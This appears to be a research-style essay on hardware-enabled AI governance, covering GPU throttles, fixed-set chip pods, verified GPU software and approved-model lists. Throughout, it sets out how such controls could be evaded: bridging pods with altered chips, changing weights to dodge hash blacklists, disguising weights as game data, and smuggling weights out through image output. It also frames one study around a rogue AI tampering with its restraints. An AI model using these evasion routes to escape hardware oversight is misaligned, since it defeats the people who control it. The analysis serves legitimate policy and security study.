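Nvidia had no way to withdraw the faulty driver from cards that people already owned. Ank's proposal would have helped, because a GPU that stops working after a few days without an update cannot run an old driver for long.

The limiter also sat mostly in software, where miners could study it on their own computers. After the firmware change of May 2021, the old driver was no longer enough to restore full speed on the later cards, and miners recovered it only with new mining software. This suggests that a check at a lower level is harder to bypass, and a limit built into the circuits might last longer still.

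The financial incentive to unlock a GPU that refuses AI work could be weaker or stronger than it was for miners. Miners lost some income every day on each limited card, and NiceHash could spread the work of unlocking the cards over all its customers. A hobbyist who wants a private chatbot loses no income and can rent a GPU elsewhere, if the rules allow it. An AI company with no other source of chips would have much more at stake than any miner.

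People also have motives other than daily profit for bypassing restrictions. Nvidia's CMP mining cards have the opposite restriction, with reduced performance in general computing, and they lost most of their value when Ethereum mining ended. Xing tested a method from the open-source community on one of these cards and reports that it partly restored the card's AI performance, more than tripling the speed of language models at some levels of precision.

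A government could enforce a limit by law, which Nvidia could not. The limiter was one company's sales policy, and mining remained legal in most countries. If the law required GPUs to refuse AI workloads, the police could go after a company that openly offered an unlocking program, as NiceHash did, but they would have more trouble with anonymous programmers abroad.

Legal penalties would not prevent a mistake like the one Nvidia made in March 2021. If a company released a driver for its no-AI GPU every month for ten years, it would sign 120 drivers, and a single faulty one could unlock every card that accepted it.

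## Can a GPU be made slow at AI and fast at everything else?

Nvidia's mining limiter had to recognise mining before it could slow it down. A GPU maker could skip that step by building every card with too little of something that AI needs and other work doesn't, but such a thing is hard to find. AI needs circuits that multiply matrices, memory that delivers the weights quickly and, for large models, fast links between chips. Games also rely on fast memory and use the matrix circuits for neural networks such as DLSS, but they have almost no use for the links.

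### Fewer matrix units, slower memory

Recent Nvidia GPUs have general arithmetic circuits and matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A maker could leave out most of the matrix units, but the general circuits can do the same multiplications, only more slowly. In 2004, Oh and Jung ran a neural network on a gaming card that had no matrix units.

Having few matrix units also barely slows a chatbot with one user, because the chip is idle most of the time while weights arrive from memory. Nvidia designed its H20 chip mainly for export, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), and kept it within the US performance limits of the time. IFP's *The H20 Problem* nevertheless describes it as powerful for inference, and reports that three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s.

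Cutting memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory delivers each second, would slow the chatbot more. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that modern AI chips need very high memory bandwidth. In December 2024, the US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China.

Limiting a card's memory bandwidth could ruin a game and still leave a chatbot usable. Suppose a card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second and runs the eight-billion-weight model mentioned earlier, which requires reading 16 gigabytes for each token (a word or part of a word). The card can produce at most about 62 tokens a second. With one eighth of the bandwidth, it could still produce nearly eight, which is faster than most people read. A game equally dependent on memory bandwidth would fall from 80 frames a second to ten.

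### Capped links

The first US export rule on AI chips, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded a performance limit and its links to other devices could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then offered the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* describes as basically identical to the restricted chips except for slower links and, in the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic.

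A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed as a test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the changes were a response to buyers who could combine many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. The Bureau seems to have brought link speed back since then, because the House Select Committee on the CCP listed it in August 2025 among four measures the Bureau was using.

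In the 2023 rule, the Bureau also asked the public for technical solutions that would let it exempt chips, and computers containing them, from the controls. Chaudhry and Klein (2024) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, in *FLI Response to BIS*. They described one approach the Bureau had in mind, in which a chip would need remote approval if it detected that it was part of a cluster above a certain size or link speed. They also recommended a pilot programme.

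Such an exemption would suit gaming cards, since a player needs one card while training a large model takes thousands. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already left some high-end gaming chips out of the controls, and for a small number of others it required exporters to notify it of shipments. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that Chinese buyers could use consumer GPUs in place of data-centre ones. A card that could not join a cluster would be a much poorer substitute.

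RAND, an American research organisation, published an 81-page paper on this question by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues on 18 January 2024. Its abstract, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, lists the policy aims that hardware-enabled governance mechanisms could support, the attacks they might face and possible protections. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the paper introduced the "fixed set".

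The Bureau of Industry and Security does not appear to have adopted a technical exemption. Its April 2024 follow-up, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), corrected the 2023 rules. Attention in Congress moved towards finding out where chips are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would require security mechanisms in controlled chips, possibly including regular location checks. In January 2026, the Bureau eased its rules for certain chips going to China by reviewing applications case by case, as Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) explains.

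Some proposals still include the fixed set. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, recommends it along with slower links, but warns that some of the mechanisms it lists may need years of research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets in a plan for pausing large training runs worldwide, but acknowledges that not all of its mechanisms are ready to deploy.

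### How a fixed set would work

In a fixed set, the maker assembles chips into a pod. The chips exchange data at full speed inside the pod, but each has only a slow connection to anything outside it. A trusted security component would check the pod's connections, and the chips would disable themselves if they detected altered firmware or an extra chip.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and would exchange data only with a limited number of chips it had verified. A regulator could raise or lower that limit later.

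The slow connection matters because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. In a common arrangement, each chip calculates corrections to the weights from its own share of the data, and the chips then average their corrections. For a model with eight billion weights, the corrections might come to 16 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 0.03 seconds at 600 gigabytes a second, but 16 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. If the chips do this after every training step, and each step takes about a second, the slower connection leaves them idle most of the time.

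Developers can reduce the delay by exchanging corrections less often. If the chips exchanged them only once every 500 steps, the slow link would again add about 0.03 seconds per step on average. Training doesn't always work as well this way, but O'Gara and colleagues expect these decentralised methods to improve and become a larger problem for capped links.

A user could also get round the cap more directly by sending data through the computer's main processor instead of the direct links between GPUs, though this would be slower. An attacker who managed to alter a few chips could use them as bridges between pods, which is much cheaper than altering every chip in a cluster. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues ask whether anyone can securely add a replacement to a pod whose membership is supposed to be fixed.

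It is also unclear which component should count the chips. A network switch detects only the devices connected directly to it, so it cannot measure the size of the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and limiting who receives the keys. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the main processor, but it would probably need more of them for its fast links to other GPUs.

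Even a perfect fixed set would hinder only large training runs. It would not produce the no-AI GPU that ank wanted for the home.

### The Princeton throttle

In their July 2026 study, Ma and Forzani looked for chip resources that AI needs more than other work does. They were mainly worried about a capable AI model that misbehaves while running on somebody's GPU and has enough access to tamper with the software meant to restrain it. Their chip would run AI at full speed until a trusted authority decided to slow it down.

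They concentrated on the memory system. A GPU keeps the model in its main memory, called DRAM. The L2 cache is a smaller, faster store on the chip, which all the processing cores use. Each core also has its own small "shared memory" for the numbers it is working on. An on-chip network carries data between the cores and the L2 cache.

Ma and Forzani tested ten ways of restricting this system on a simulated Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. They cut each resource to one eighth of normal, or raised a delay to eight times normal, and measured the effect on matrix multiplications typical of current language models.

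A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one word or part of a word at a time.

| Control | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size, by closing sections called ways | 80% | 3% | Yes |
| L2 latency (delay) | 3% | 80% | Yes |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | Yes |
| Shared-memory port rate | 63% | 17% | Yes |
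| L2 size, by removing sets | 71% | 1% | No |
| On-chip network clock | 87% | 59% | No |
| L2 clock | 70% | 30% | No |
| DRAM clock | 60% | 68% | No |
| DRAM bandwidth | 34% | 51% | No |
| DRAM latency | 12% | 36% | No |

The two phases react differently because they reuse data to different degrees. In the simulated prefill, the chip processed a prompt of 4,096 words or parts of words at once, so it could use each weight 4,096 times. Different cores need the same data at different moments, and the L2 cache saves them from fetching it repeatedly from the slower DRAM. In a much smaller cache, new data pushes out the old before the cores have finished with it, so they have to fetch it again.

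Extra delay barely affects prefill because there is so much arithmetic to do that the core can work on one group of calculations while another waits for data.

In the simulated decode, the chip wrote the next word of 128 answers at a time, so it could use each weight only 128 times. That was too little arithmetic to keep the chip busy while it waited for data, so higher L2 cache latency slowed decode. A smaller L2 cache made hardly any difference because decode kept little data there.

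To slow a whole conversation, the chip would therefore need at least one control for each phase. Ma and Forzani also tried the controls in pairs, setting each to roughly halve the speed on its own. Two independent controls would together cut the speed to about a quarter, but most pairs cut it less, because one bottleneck masked some of the other's effect. A few pairs cut it more. In prefill, for example, a smaller L2 cache sends more requests to DRAM, so slowing DRAM as well has a larger effect.

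Ma and Forzani rejected the clock controls because they slow too many kinds of work. Removing sets from the L2 cache gave erratic results because some settings spread the data unevenly and slowed the chip more than settings that removed more sets.

### What the controls would cost

All four chosen controls adapt circuits that chip designers already know. The chip shrinks its cache by no longer putting new data into some of the cache's ways. A buffer adds latency by holding each request for a set number of clock cycles. A counter limits bandwidth by releasing replies at fixed intervals, and an extra layer of traffic control makes several banks of shared memory take turns.

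Ma and Forzani estimate that each control would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Their detailed figures are 5,120 for cache size, 10,680 for latency, 10,400 for bandwidth and none for shared memory. Two of these are slightly over 10,000, but all four together would be negligible on a chip with billions of transistors.

The chip can switch a control on within one clock cycle, though the full effect takes longer. Prefill took about 5,000 cycles to settle at its new speed with the shared-memory control and about 80,000 with the smaller cache, where old data stays usable until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake, but either delay would be short enough.

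### Does other work stay fast?

Ma and Forzani ran six non-AI programs from Nvidia's CUDA samples, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The three L2 controls slowed all six far less than they slowed the AI work. The shared-memory control did the same, with the clear exception of FDTD3d, which repeatedly updates each point of a three-dimensional grid from the points around it. Like the AI work, FDTD3d depends on shared memory, and it slowed down markedly. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly every program along with the AI.

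This is encouraging, but the test was small. The programs were demonstrations run with default settings, and a full-sized simulation could depend more on the L2 cache. None was a commercial game, and a throttle that slows matrix multiplication might also slow DLSS.

The AI results are also simulated, because nobody has built a chip with these controls. Ma and Forzani estimated the running times of three whole language models by adding up the simulated times of their main operations, leaving out the smaller ones. They used a real A100 only to see how the calculations use the hardware without throttling. They expect newer GPUs to respond similarly because those chips still depend on caches and shared memory, but they did not simulate one.

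The 80 per cent figure for decode may be too high for a chatbot at home. The simulated chip was serving 128 requests at once, while a home user usually makes one. With a single request, the chip uses each weight only once and spends most of its time fetching weights from DRAM. Ma and Forzani found that attention, one part of decode, already works this way and was far less sensitive to L2 latency than the rest. A throttle for home use might have to restrict DRAM instead, which they advise avoiding where possible because it puts more strain on the rest of the system.

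### Who switches the throttle on?

Ma and Forzani leave detection to others. They suggest that the chip might one day classify a model's behaviour itself, if researchers come to understand more of what happens inside AI models. Otherwise, an outside authority would have to send a cryptographically signed trigger. For a home GPU that must recognise AI workloads, the first option still depends on solving detection, and the second requires someone to know what the owner is running.

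A maker could avoid both by leaving the controls on permanently. Ma and Forzani do not propose this, but it would turn their throttle into a fixed limit that needs no trigger. Any damage to games or scientific programs would then be permanent as well.

Ma and Forzani describe the throttle as impossible to bypass, but they assume that nobody can alter the circuits on the chip. Software cannot reach the controls, so a hobbyist could not bypass the throttle with a modified driver, but a state with a chip laboratory might be able to alter the circuits. Ma and Forzani also argue that rewriting the AI software would recover little speed, because the programs they used already adapt to the hardware. They did not test this against programmers trying to beat the throttle, who could, for example, store the weights in fewer bits so that the chip has less data to move.

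### Five slow chips for one fast one

A chip that loses 80 per cent of its speed still runs AI at a fifth of the normal rate, so five of them can do the work of one normal chip if the job divides perfectly. Answering questions from many users divides almost this well, because each chip can handle different questions.

Jobs that are harder to split between chips need more of them. Suppose a job takes a normal chip ten hours, and one tenth of it has to run on a single chip. That tenth takes a normal chip one hour and a slowed chip five. The other nine hours of work would take one slowed chip 45 hours, so nine slowed chips can finish it in five. The owner therefore needs nine slowed chips, not five, to match the normal one. If one fifth of the job had to run on a single chip, that part alone would take a slowed chip ten hours, and no number of slowed chips could finish the job sooner than the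 normal chip.

Slowing a card can still make it a bad buy. An 80 per cent cut to the speed of the rented RTX 5090s in the *Puro-2B* project would have reduced their peak computing power per dollar from two and a half times that of the professional card to half. This deters people only while unthrottled chips are available, and only if they care about the price.

Large training runs would slow down the most if a maker combined the throttle with capped links. A company could buy five times as many chips, but those chips would have to exchange corrections over slow connections.

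## Could a mathematically verified operating system keep AI off a GPU?

Ank wanted the no-AI GPU to run a "Mathematically Proven Secure GPU OS". Researchers have proved that a small operating system does exactly what its designers specified, and a separate group has built a checker for GPU programs that works in a related way. Both stop programs from interfering with each other, but neither would keep AI off a GPU, because an AI model can run within the same rules as a game.

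### From specification to proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a written specification. A test tries only some of the possible inputs, but a proof can cover them all. For example, a routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, far too many for any computer to try.

Take a GPU program that has to set 1,000 numbers in memory to zero. A GPU runs many copies of a program side by side, called threads, and starts them in groups of a fixed size. Four groups of 256 make 1,024 threads, slightly more than the job needs. An engineer could verify the program in four steps:

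1. Write the specification. The program must never write outside places 0 to 999.
2. Model the program. Thread t of group g calculates the place p = 256g + t, and writes a zero there only if p is less than 1,000.
3. Prove that the model meets the specification. Neither g nor t is ever negative, so p is never below 0. The program writes only when p is below 1,000, so every write lands in places 0 to 999.
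4. List the assumptions. The chip has to multiply, add and compare correctly, and the program on the chip has to be the one in the model.

The proof covers only what is in the specification. If a program writes zeros where it should write ones, and the specification doesn't cover this, the program can still pass verification.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control over the hardware, and a microkernel is a very small one. seL4 manages memory, processor time and messages between programs. Nearly everything else, including device drivers, runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel.

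Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described the proof in *seL4* (2009). Their specification sets out what the kernel should do in response to each request, but not how. A more detailed version, which they generated from a prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The finished kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor more directly. The team proved that the detailed version does only what the specification allows, and that the C program does only what the detailed version allows. People worked out the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

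The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's lines of C. The proof itself was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Klein and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 went into general tools, and the team expected a similar kernel to need only six in total. People using the early kernel had found 16 defects, and verifying the C program uncovered another 144.

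Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. One simple new feature took less than a week to verify. Another feature affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions that other parts of the proof relied on. GPU makers update their drivers all the time, often to support new games.

The group has since extended the proof to cover, for some processors, the binary code that the chip runs. seL4's website also lists proofs of three security properties for some configurations. A program cannot change data without permission (integrity), block other programs' access to resources (availability) or learn their information without permission (confidentiality). The project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. People have found defects in unverified versions, including the one for multicore processors.

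The seL4 proofs depend on assumptions listed in the project's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work correctly and be free of tampering, so the proofs do not cover physical attacks. The assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must also be correct. The confidentiality proof does not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations.

seL4's proof assumes that the computer has no devices that read and write memory directly, without going through the main processor, or that any such devices behave properly. A misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. A GPU is one of these devices, so if seL4 ran on a PC's main processor, the GPU's driver would need its own proof. A designer could instead put a verified kernel on the GPU, on the small processor that runs its firmware.

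### Why isolation doesn't exclude AI

A sandbox limits what a program can reach. A proof that a sandbox works shows, roughly, that no program can read or write memory outside what it was assigned. The seL4 proof makes no assumption about how user programs behave, so it covers programs that are "benign, buggy, or malicious". This is valuable for security because nobody has to inspect a program before running it.

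The proof is useless for recognising AI because it holds for every program, including a chatbot. The eight-billion-weight model from the earlier examples needs 16 gigabytes for its weights, some working space, and a way to receive questions and return answers. A sandbox can provide all of these, and the model then runs normally without touching anything outside it.

An engineer would have to prove that the GPU runs no AI, and there is no agreed specification of that. One attempt might be "the GPU never multiplies tables larger than four by four". That is precise, but it would block much scientific software, and a programmer could build a large multiplication out of small ones. Another might be "the GPU never uses numbers that came from training". This is closer to what people mean by AI, but it would ban DLSS, and nobody can tell from a list of numbers alone how it was produced. Even with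 a perfect definition, no checker could apply it correctly to every program, because of Rice's theorem.

"The GPU runs only signed code" is much easier to specify. Every program the GPU starts must have a signature that is valid for that program under the maker's public key. Each of these terms has an exact definition. The proof would have to cover the code that loads a program, checks its signature and starts it, along with anything that could bypass that code.

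A GPU with a verified operating system would still run anything its maker signed by mistake, such as the Nvidia driver that accidentally removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining. Model weights are data rather than code, so a signed program could also load unsigned weights unless the specification covered them too.

### What a proof would have to cover on a GPU

A GPU depends on several pieces of software besides its firmware, and most are much larger than seL4. Mai, Zhao and colleagues measured some of them in *Honeycomb* (2023), a study of how to run GPU programs securely. The essential parts of AMD's Linux driver for the RX 6900 XT gaming card had about 608,000 lines of code, 70 times as many as seL4. The compiler tools, which translate programs into the chip's machine code, had about two million.

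The seL4-specific part of the proof took 11 person-years. At that rate, verifying that driver would take about 770 person-years if the effort grew in proportion to the code. If the seL4-specific part took only six person-years, as the team hoped it would next time, the driver would take about 420. The real figure could be higher, because the parts of a driver depend on one another, or much lower if AI wrote most of the proof.

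Designers can avoid most of this work by putting the important checks in a small piece of code that the rest of the system cannot bypass. Honeycomb does this for cloud customers who share a GPU but don't trust each other. Its design assumes that an attacker may control the driver, the compiler and the computer's operating system.

Before a GPU program starts, Honeycomb's validator reads the machine code and calculates which addresses each instruction could reach, much as in the example with 1,000 zeros. It accepts the program only if every access stays in a permitted region of memory and the program cannot jump to an unexpected place in its code. When an address depends on a number that the program reads while running, the validator cannot calculate the range in advance, so the programmer has to add a runtime check.

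Two monitors enforce the results. One sits beside the customer's application and starts only GPU programs that have passed validation. The other sits between the driver and the GPU and blocks commands that would give one customer access to another's memory.

With this design, a mistake in the driver or compiler should not expose anyone's data. The code that users have to trust shrinks from about 1.5 million lines to 83,000, which is still nearly ten times the size of seL4. Mai and colleagues describe the validator's analysis as sound, meaning it never approves an unsafe access, but they do not report a machine-checked proof of the validator itself.

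Honeycomb also relies on AMD's firmware, which it passes to the chip without examining it because the hardware checks the signature. The team could find no public specification of how the card should start up, so they recorded a normal start and studied the driver's source code to work out the rules. They found five security bugs in the driver, which its developers confirmed and fixed.

| Part of the GPU system | What it does | What the work so far offers |
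|---|---|---|
| Driver | Turns requests into commands for the chip | Honeycomb monitors its commands, so users need not trust it |
| Firmware | Starts the chip and controls its basic functions | Honeycomb relies on the maker's signature |
| Scheduler | Decides which threads run, where and when | Honeycomb relies on the chip's own scheduler |
| Compiler | Translates programs into machine code | Honeycomb checks the machine code instead |
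| Memory protection | Keeps each job in its own region | Honeycomb checks accesses before the program starts |

Nvidia has written some security-critical firmware in SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program is free of certain errors, such as reading past the end of a table. These proofs make the firmware harder to break into, but they do not distinguish AI workloads from others.

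### How AI programs did in Honeycomb

Mai and colleagues tested a prototype on 23 applications. Nineteen were scientific benchmarks and one found edges in images. The other three used neural networks: ResNet18, which classifies images; BERT, a language model; and NanoGPT, a program for training language models, which they used to train GPT-2 further on Shakespeare.

The applications' running times ranged from 11 per cent shorter to 27 per cent longer than usual. BERT took 2 per cent longer, and NanoGPT took no longer than usual. Checking all of NanoGPT's GPU code added a one-time delay of 162 milliseconds when the program loaded.

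The neural networks were among the easier programs to verify. BERT and ResNet18 needed no added checks, though NanoGPT needed some for its sorting routines. Nine of the 19 scientific benchmarks also needed them. Matrix multiplication accesses memory in a regular pattern, so the validator can easily calculate which addresses it will use. A GPU that accepted only programs with provably safe memory access would therefore be more likely to accept a chatbot than some physics simulations.

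A designer could still reuse part of Honeycomb in a GPU with an approved list. Honeycomb's monitor already blocks any GPU program that has not passed validation, and it could check for a signature at the same point.

### The case for requiring proofs

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Tegmark and Omohundro, argues for "provably compliant hardware", devices that can be proven to follow a formal specification. One example is a GPU that runs only programs that come with a proof that they meet its safety rules. The computer scientist George Necula proposed such programs, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s.

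Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal gets round Rice's theorem by making whoever submits a program supply the proof. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. They mention that a checker for a system called Metamath has only 300 lines of code and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. The checker could be small enough to verify thoroughly. Even an untrustworthy AI could write both the program and its proof, because a false proof would fail the check.

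Tegmark and Omohundro's rule would probably keep today's AI models off the GPU, although they do not want to ban AI. They expect most powerful programs with safety proofs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover useful methods, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that this need not make the programs slower, because the advantage of neural networks lies in how they learn, and other kinds of program can run the finished method as efficiently.

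They also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is correct in principle for an exact model of a computer, because one could check every state. But 16 gigabytes of memory alone has about 2 to the power of 128 billion possible states, far too many to check, so a system could be safe even though nobody can find a proof of manageable length.

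AI has made the proof-writing part of the plan more realistic. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI wrote programs that passed verification 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The rates are probably higher by now, but somebody still has to supply the specification, and there is none for a no-AI GPU.

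### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly attacked the idea of proving that AI is safe in the real world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the feared harms happen in a physical world that nobody can model completely. For example, engineers used formal verification to check the software for the Mars landing of NASA's Perseverance rover, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. He cited an analysis that attributed only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

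Chatbots are even harder to model. The same answer might end up in a political speech or a private email, so a proof that it will do no harm would have to model its possible readers and what they might do with it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises a more practical objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a small model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Engineers could simplify the problem by treating the model's rounded numbers as exact, but the proof would then apply to a different program from the one on the chip.

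Hatfield-Dodds also criticised the broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which aims to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification, given a model of the world. In his view, this only replaces the problem of showing that the system is safe with the problem of showing that the model is accurate enough.

Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusions. He argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software or machines, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. He was mainly concerned with protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, including the hardware that AI runs on. Provable protection for that hardware would allow firm limits on an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself.

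Another commenter on Dickson's post accepted that engineers could prove that a program behaves as intended, even under attack. It is much harder to prove that the program will never harm another system. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet, and the proof would need to cover every such system.

A defender of the proposals complained that Dickson had focused on the extreme claims. Dalrymple and colleagues also list modest aims for AI hardware, such as chips that provably work only in certain places, stop working after a certain time or shut down on a remote command.

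A GPU rule such as "stop when the licence expires" concerns the chip's own signals and stored numbers, which engineers can specify exactly. Dickson's objection to this rule applies mainly to the assumptions that nobody tampers with the chip and that its clock is correct. His objection is much more serious for a rule such as "run only safe AI", because safety depends on what happens after an answer leaves the chip.

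### A GPU that releases only text and pictures

Ank's non-agentic GPU would run a model in a sandbox and release only text or pictures. A correct proof of isolation could show that the model cannot by itself open a network connection, read the owner's files or alter the firmware. In a shared data centre, the isolation could also protect one customer's data from another customer's model.

But GPUs already work much like this. When a chatbot runs on a home computer, the GPU mostly calculates numbers. Software on the main processor turns the numbers into words and, if the chatbot is an agent, also opens web pages and runs commands. That software would be outside ank's sandbox.

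Hatfield-Dodds made the same point about AI tools in general. Somebody can ask a tool which action to take next, have a short program carry out the answer, and repeat. The text "delete this folder" is harmless on a screen, but a program that treats it as a command would delete the folder. An output-only GPU would permit this loop because the model only returns text.

Limiting the output to text and pictures also doesn't usefully limit how much information gets out. Suppose a thief in a data centre ran a program that hid the 16 gigabytes of model weights in its permitted output. Getting the weights out would take nearly four years as text, at 62 tokens a second and about 17 bits a token, but only about 11 seconds as uncompressed 4K pictures at 60 frames a second. The specification would need to limit the rate of output as well as its type, and a low limit would make games impossible. Information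 could also leak through timing or power use, which Honeycomb's security model leaves out.

To break the agent's loop, the GPU would have to keep its answers away from other software. It could send them to the screen in encrypted form, as some systems do with films. That would also stop people from copying an answer into a document, and somebody could still get around it by pointing a camera at the screen and having a program read the text.

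## How could a GPU run only approved models?

Ank's less drastic option was a GPU that runs only AI models on an approved list. Phones and games consoles already block programs that their makers haven't signed, so engineers know how to build most of the parts. Models are harder to control than programs because a model reaches the GPU as a long series of numbers, as does almost all other data.

### From start-up to permission

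Neither ank nor *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety at the Level of GPUs*, the forum post of 2026, sets out the whole check. A designer could arrange it in five steps:

1. The GPU starts from code fixed permanently in the chip, which carries out secure boot.
2. The firmware reads the approved list and checks its signature and version number, so that the owner cannot add a model or bring back an older list.
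3. As a model's weights arrive, the GPU calculates their fingerprint, which engineers call a hash.
4. The GPU looks for that fingerprint on the list.
5. If it finds a match, the GPU locks the memory that holds the weights, so that nobody can swap them after the check, and lets the model run.

SHA-256, a common way of calculating fingerprints, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The fingerprint of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows how to make a file with the same fingerprint as another file.

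The approved list would be small and the check quick. Each fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so a list of a million models would need 32 megabytes. If the GPU could fingerprint two gigabytes a second, the eight-billion-weight model from the earlier examples would take eight seconds to check.

The authority could also sign each model's fingerprint and attach the signature to the file. The GPU would then store only the authority's public key and could accept models released after its last update. To withdraw approval, though, the authority would still have to send every GPU a list of cancelled signatures.

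The 2026 post proposes something like this, but its comparison with website certificates is weaker than it looks. A certificate mainly proves that the browser has reached the real owner of the address, so a fraudulent shop can get one too. Browser users also want the check to work, while someone trying to run an unapproved model wants the GPU's check to fail.

### Objections on the forums

People could easily get round a blacklist of fingerprints, as the critic in the 2025 thread expected. Adding a tiny amount to one of the model's eight billion weights would hardly change its answers, but would give it a new fingerprint that isn't on the blacklist. An approved list doesn't have this weakness, because the GPU rejects any file whose fingerprint isn't on the list.

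The critic's other objection, that nobody can tell whether a model is safe, applies equally to both kinds of list. The 2026 post suggests certifying only that the weights are the developer's originals. This would keep out versions altered to remove the safeguards, but it would still allow a model that the developer released with poor safeguards.

The post suggests putting the check in the next version of CUDA. Newer GPUs tend to work only with recent versions, so their owners could not simply stay on an old one. But AI can also run without CUDA, through a card's graphics functions. An earlier forum proposal, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, would also rely on drivers, using signed ones to disable rogue GPUs. It says a malicious company could still get some things past the regulators.

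A reader of the 2026 post thought it would be better to build the check into Nvidia's chips, as Apple builds chips that refuse software it hasn't signed. The reader added that nobody has published a way to unlock a recent iPhone running recent software, even though doing so would bring fame. Ank had cited the iPhone as a device whose protection people broke almost at once. These claims can both be true, since Apple has had many years to improve that protection.

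### Weights are ordinary data

According to the 2026 post, a GPU would refuse to load a model's "tensors" without a certificate. "Tensor" is AI software's term for a table of numbers. The GPU receives a request to reserve memory, a block of bytes to put there and a program to run, and none of these has to identify the bytes as weights. The user could store a model in the same format as a game's textures and load it with a program that contains no reference to AI.

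The GPU could check every block of data instead, however the program labels it, but then no game would run. A game may calculate new positions for its objects 60 times a second, and nobody can approve those numbers in advance. Exempting small blocks would let unapproved models through, because a user could split a 16-gigabyte model into 16,000 blocks of one megabyte.

A GPU that accepts any program cannot enforce a list of approved models, so the designer has to approve programs as well. The GPU would start only signed programs, and a signed AI program would check that a model's weights are approved before using them. The GPU would then have no program that could run an unapproved model.

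Even this fails if an approved program is too flexible. A mathematics package that multiplies any tables its user enters can run a neural network. Web browsers are a bigger problem. Chrome has let websites send their own graphics programs to the GPU since 2011 and general computing programs since 2023, and people already use the newer feature to run language models in web pages. Approving Chrome would allow all of those programs unless Google removed both features or the GPU checked each program separately.

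### The price of approving programs

Large game studios could probably tolerate the change, since they already submit their games to console makers for approval. On a player's PC, however, the driver translates a game's shaders into machine code, and the result depends on the card and the driver version. The authority would have to either approve a separate translation for every combination of card and driver version, or approve the untranslated shaders and trust the driver to translate them correctly.

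Small developers would have more trouble. Ank wanted them to register under stricter rules than those of Apple's App Store, so that GPU makers would know they were "good people". Somebody who makes a free game at weekends might not bother to register, and players who write game modifications would need approval too. GPU makers could take a commission of up to 15 to 30 per cent from companies that sell access to their models, while free models would stay free.

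Researchers would suffer most, because they change their programs constantly. If 10,000 research groups each tried 20 new versions a day, the authority would receive 200,000 programs daily, too many for people to review. Software could handle the volume, but it would have to detect disguised neural networks, which is the problem the list was supposed to avoid.

Console makers give registered developers special machines that run unsigned programs. A GPU maker could do the same for universities, but those GPUs would run any model, so buyers who wanted unrestricted AI would have a reason to get hold of them.

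Petrie and Aarne describe a compromise in which AI developers could reach the hardware only through an approved framework with a limited set of functions. The framework could require the model's size and structure at the start, or leave out functions that a forbidden job would need. Developers would have to adapt their work to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest modifying an existing tool such as PyTorch, which many AI researchers use, but warn that its code may have security holes because it was not written for this purpose.

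### When somebody alters an approved model

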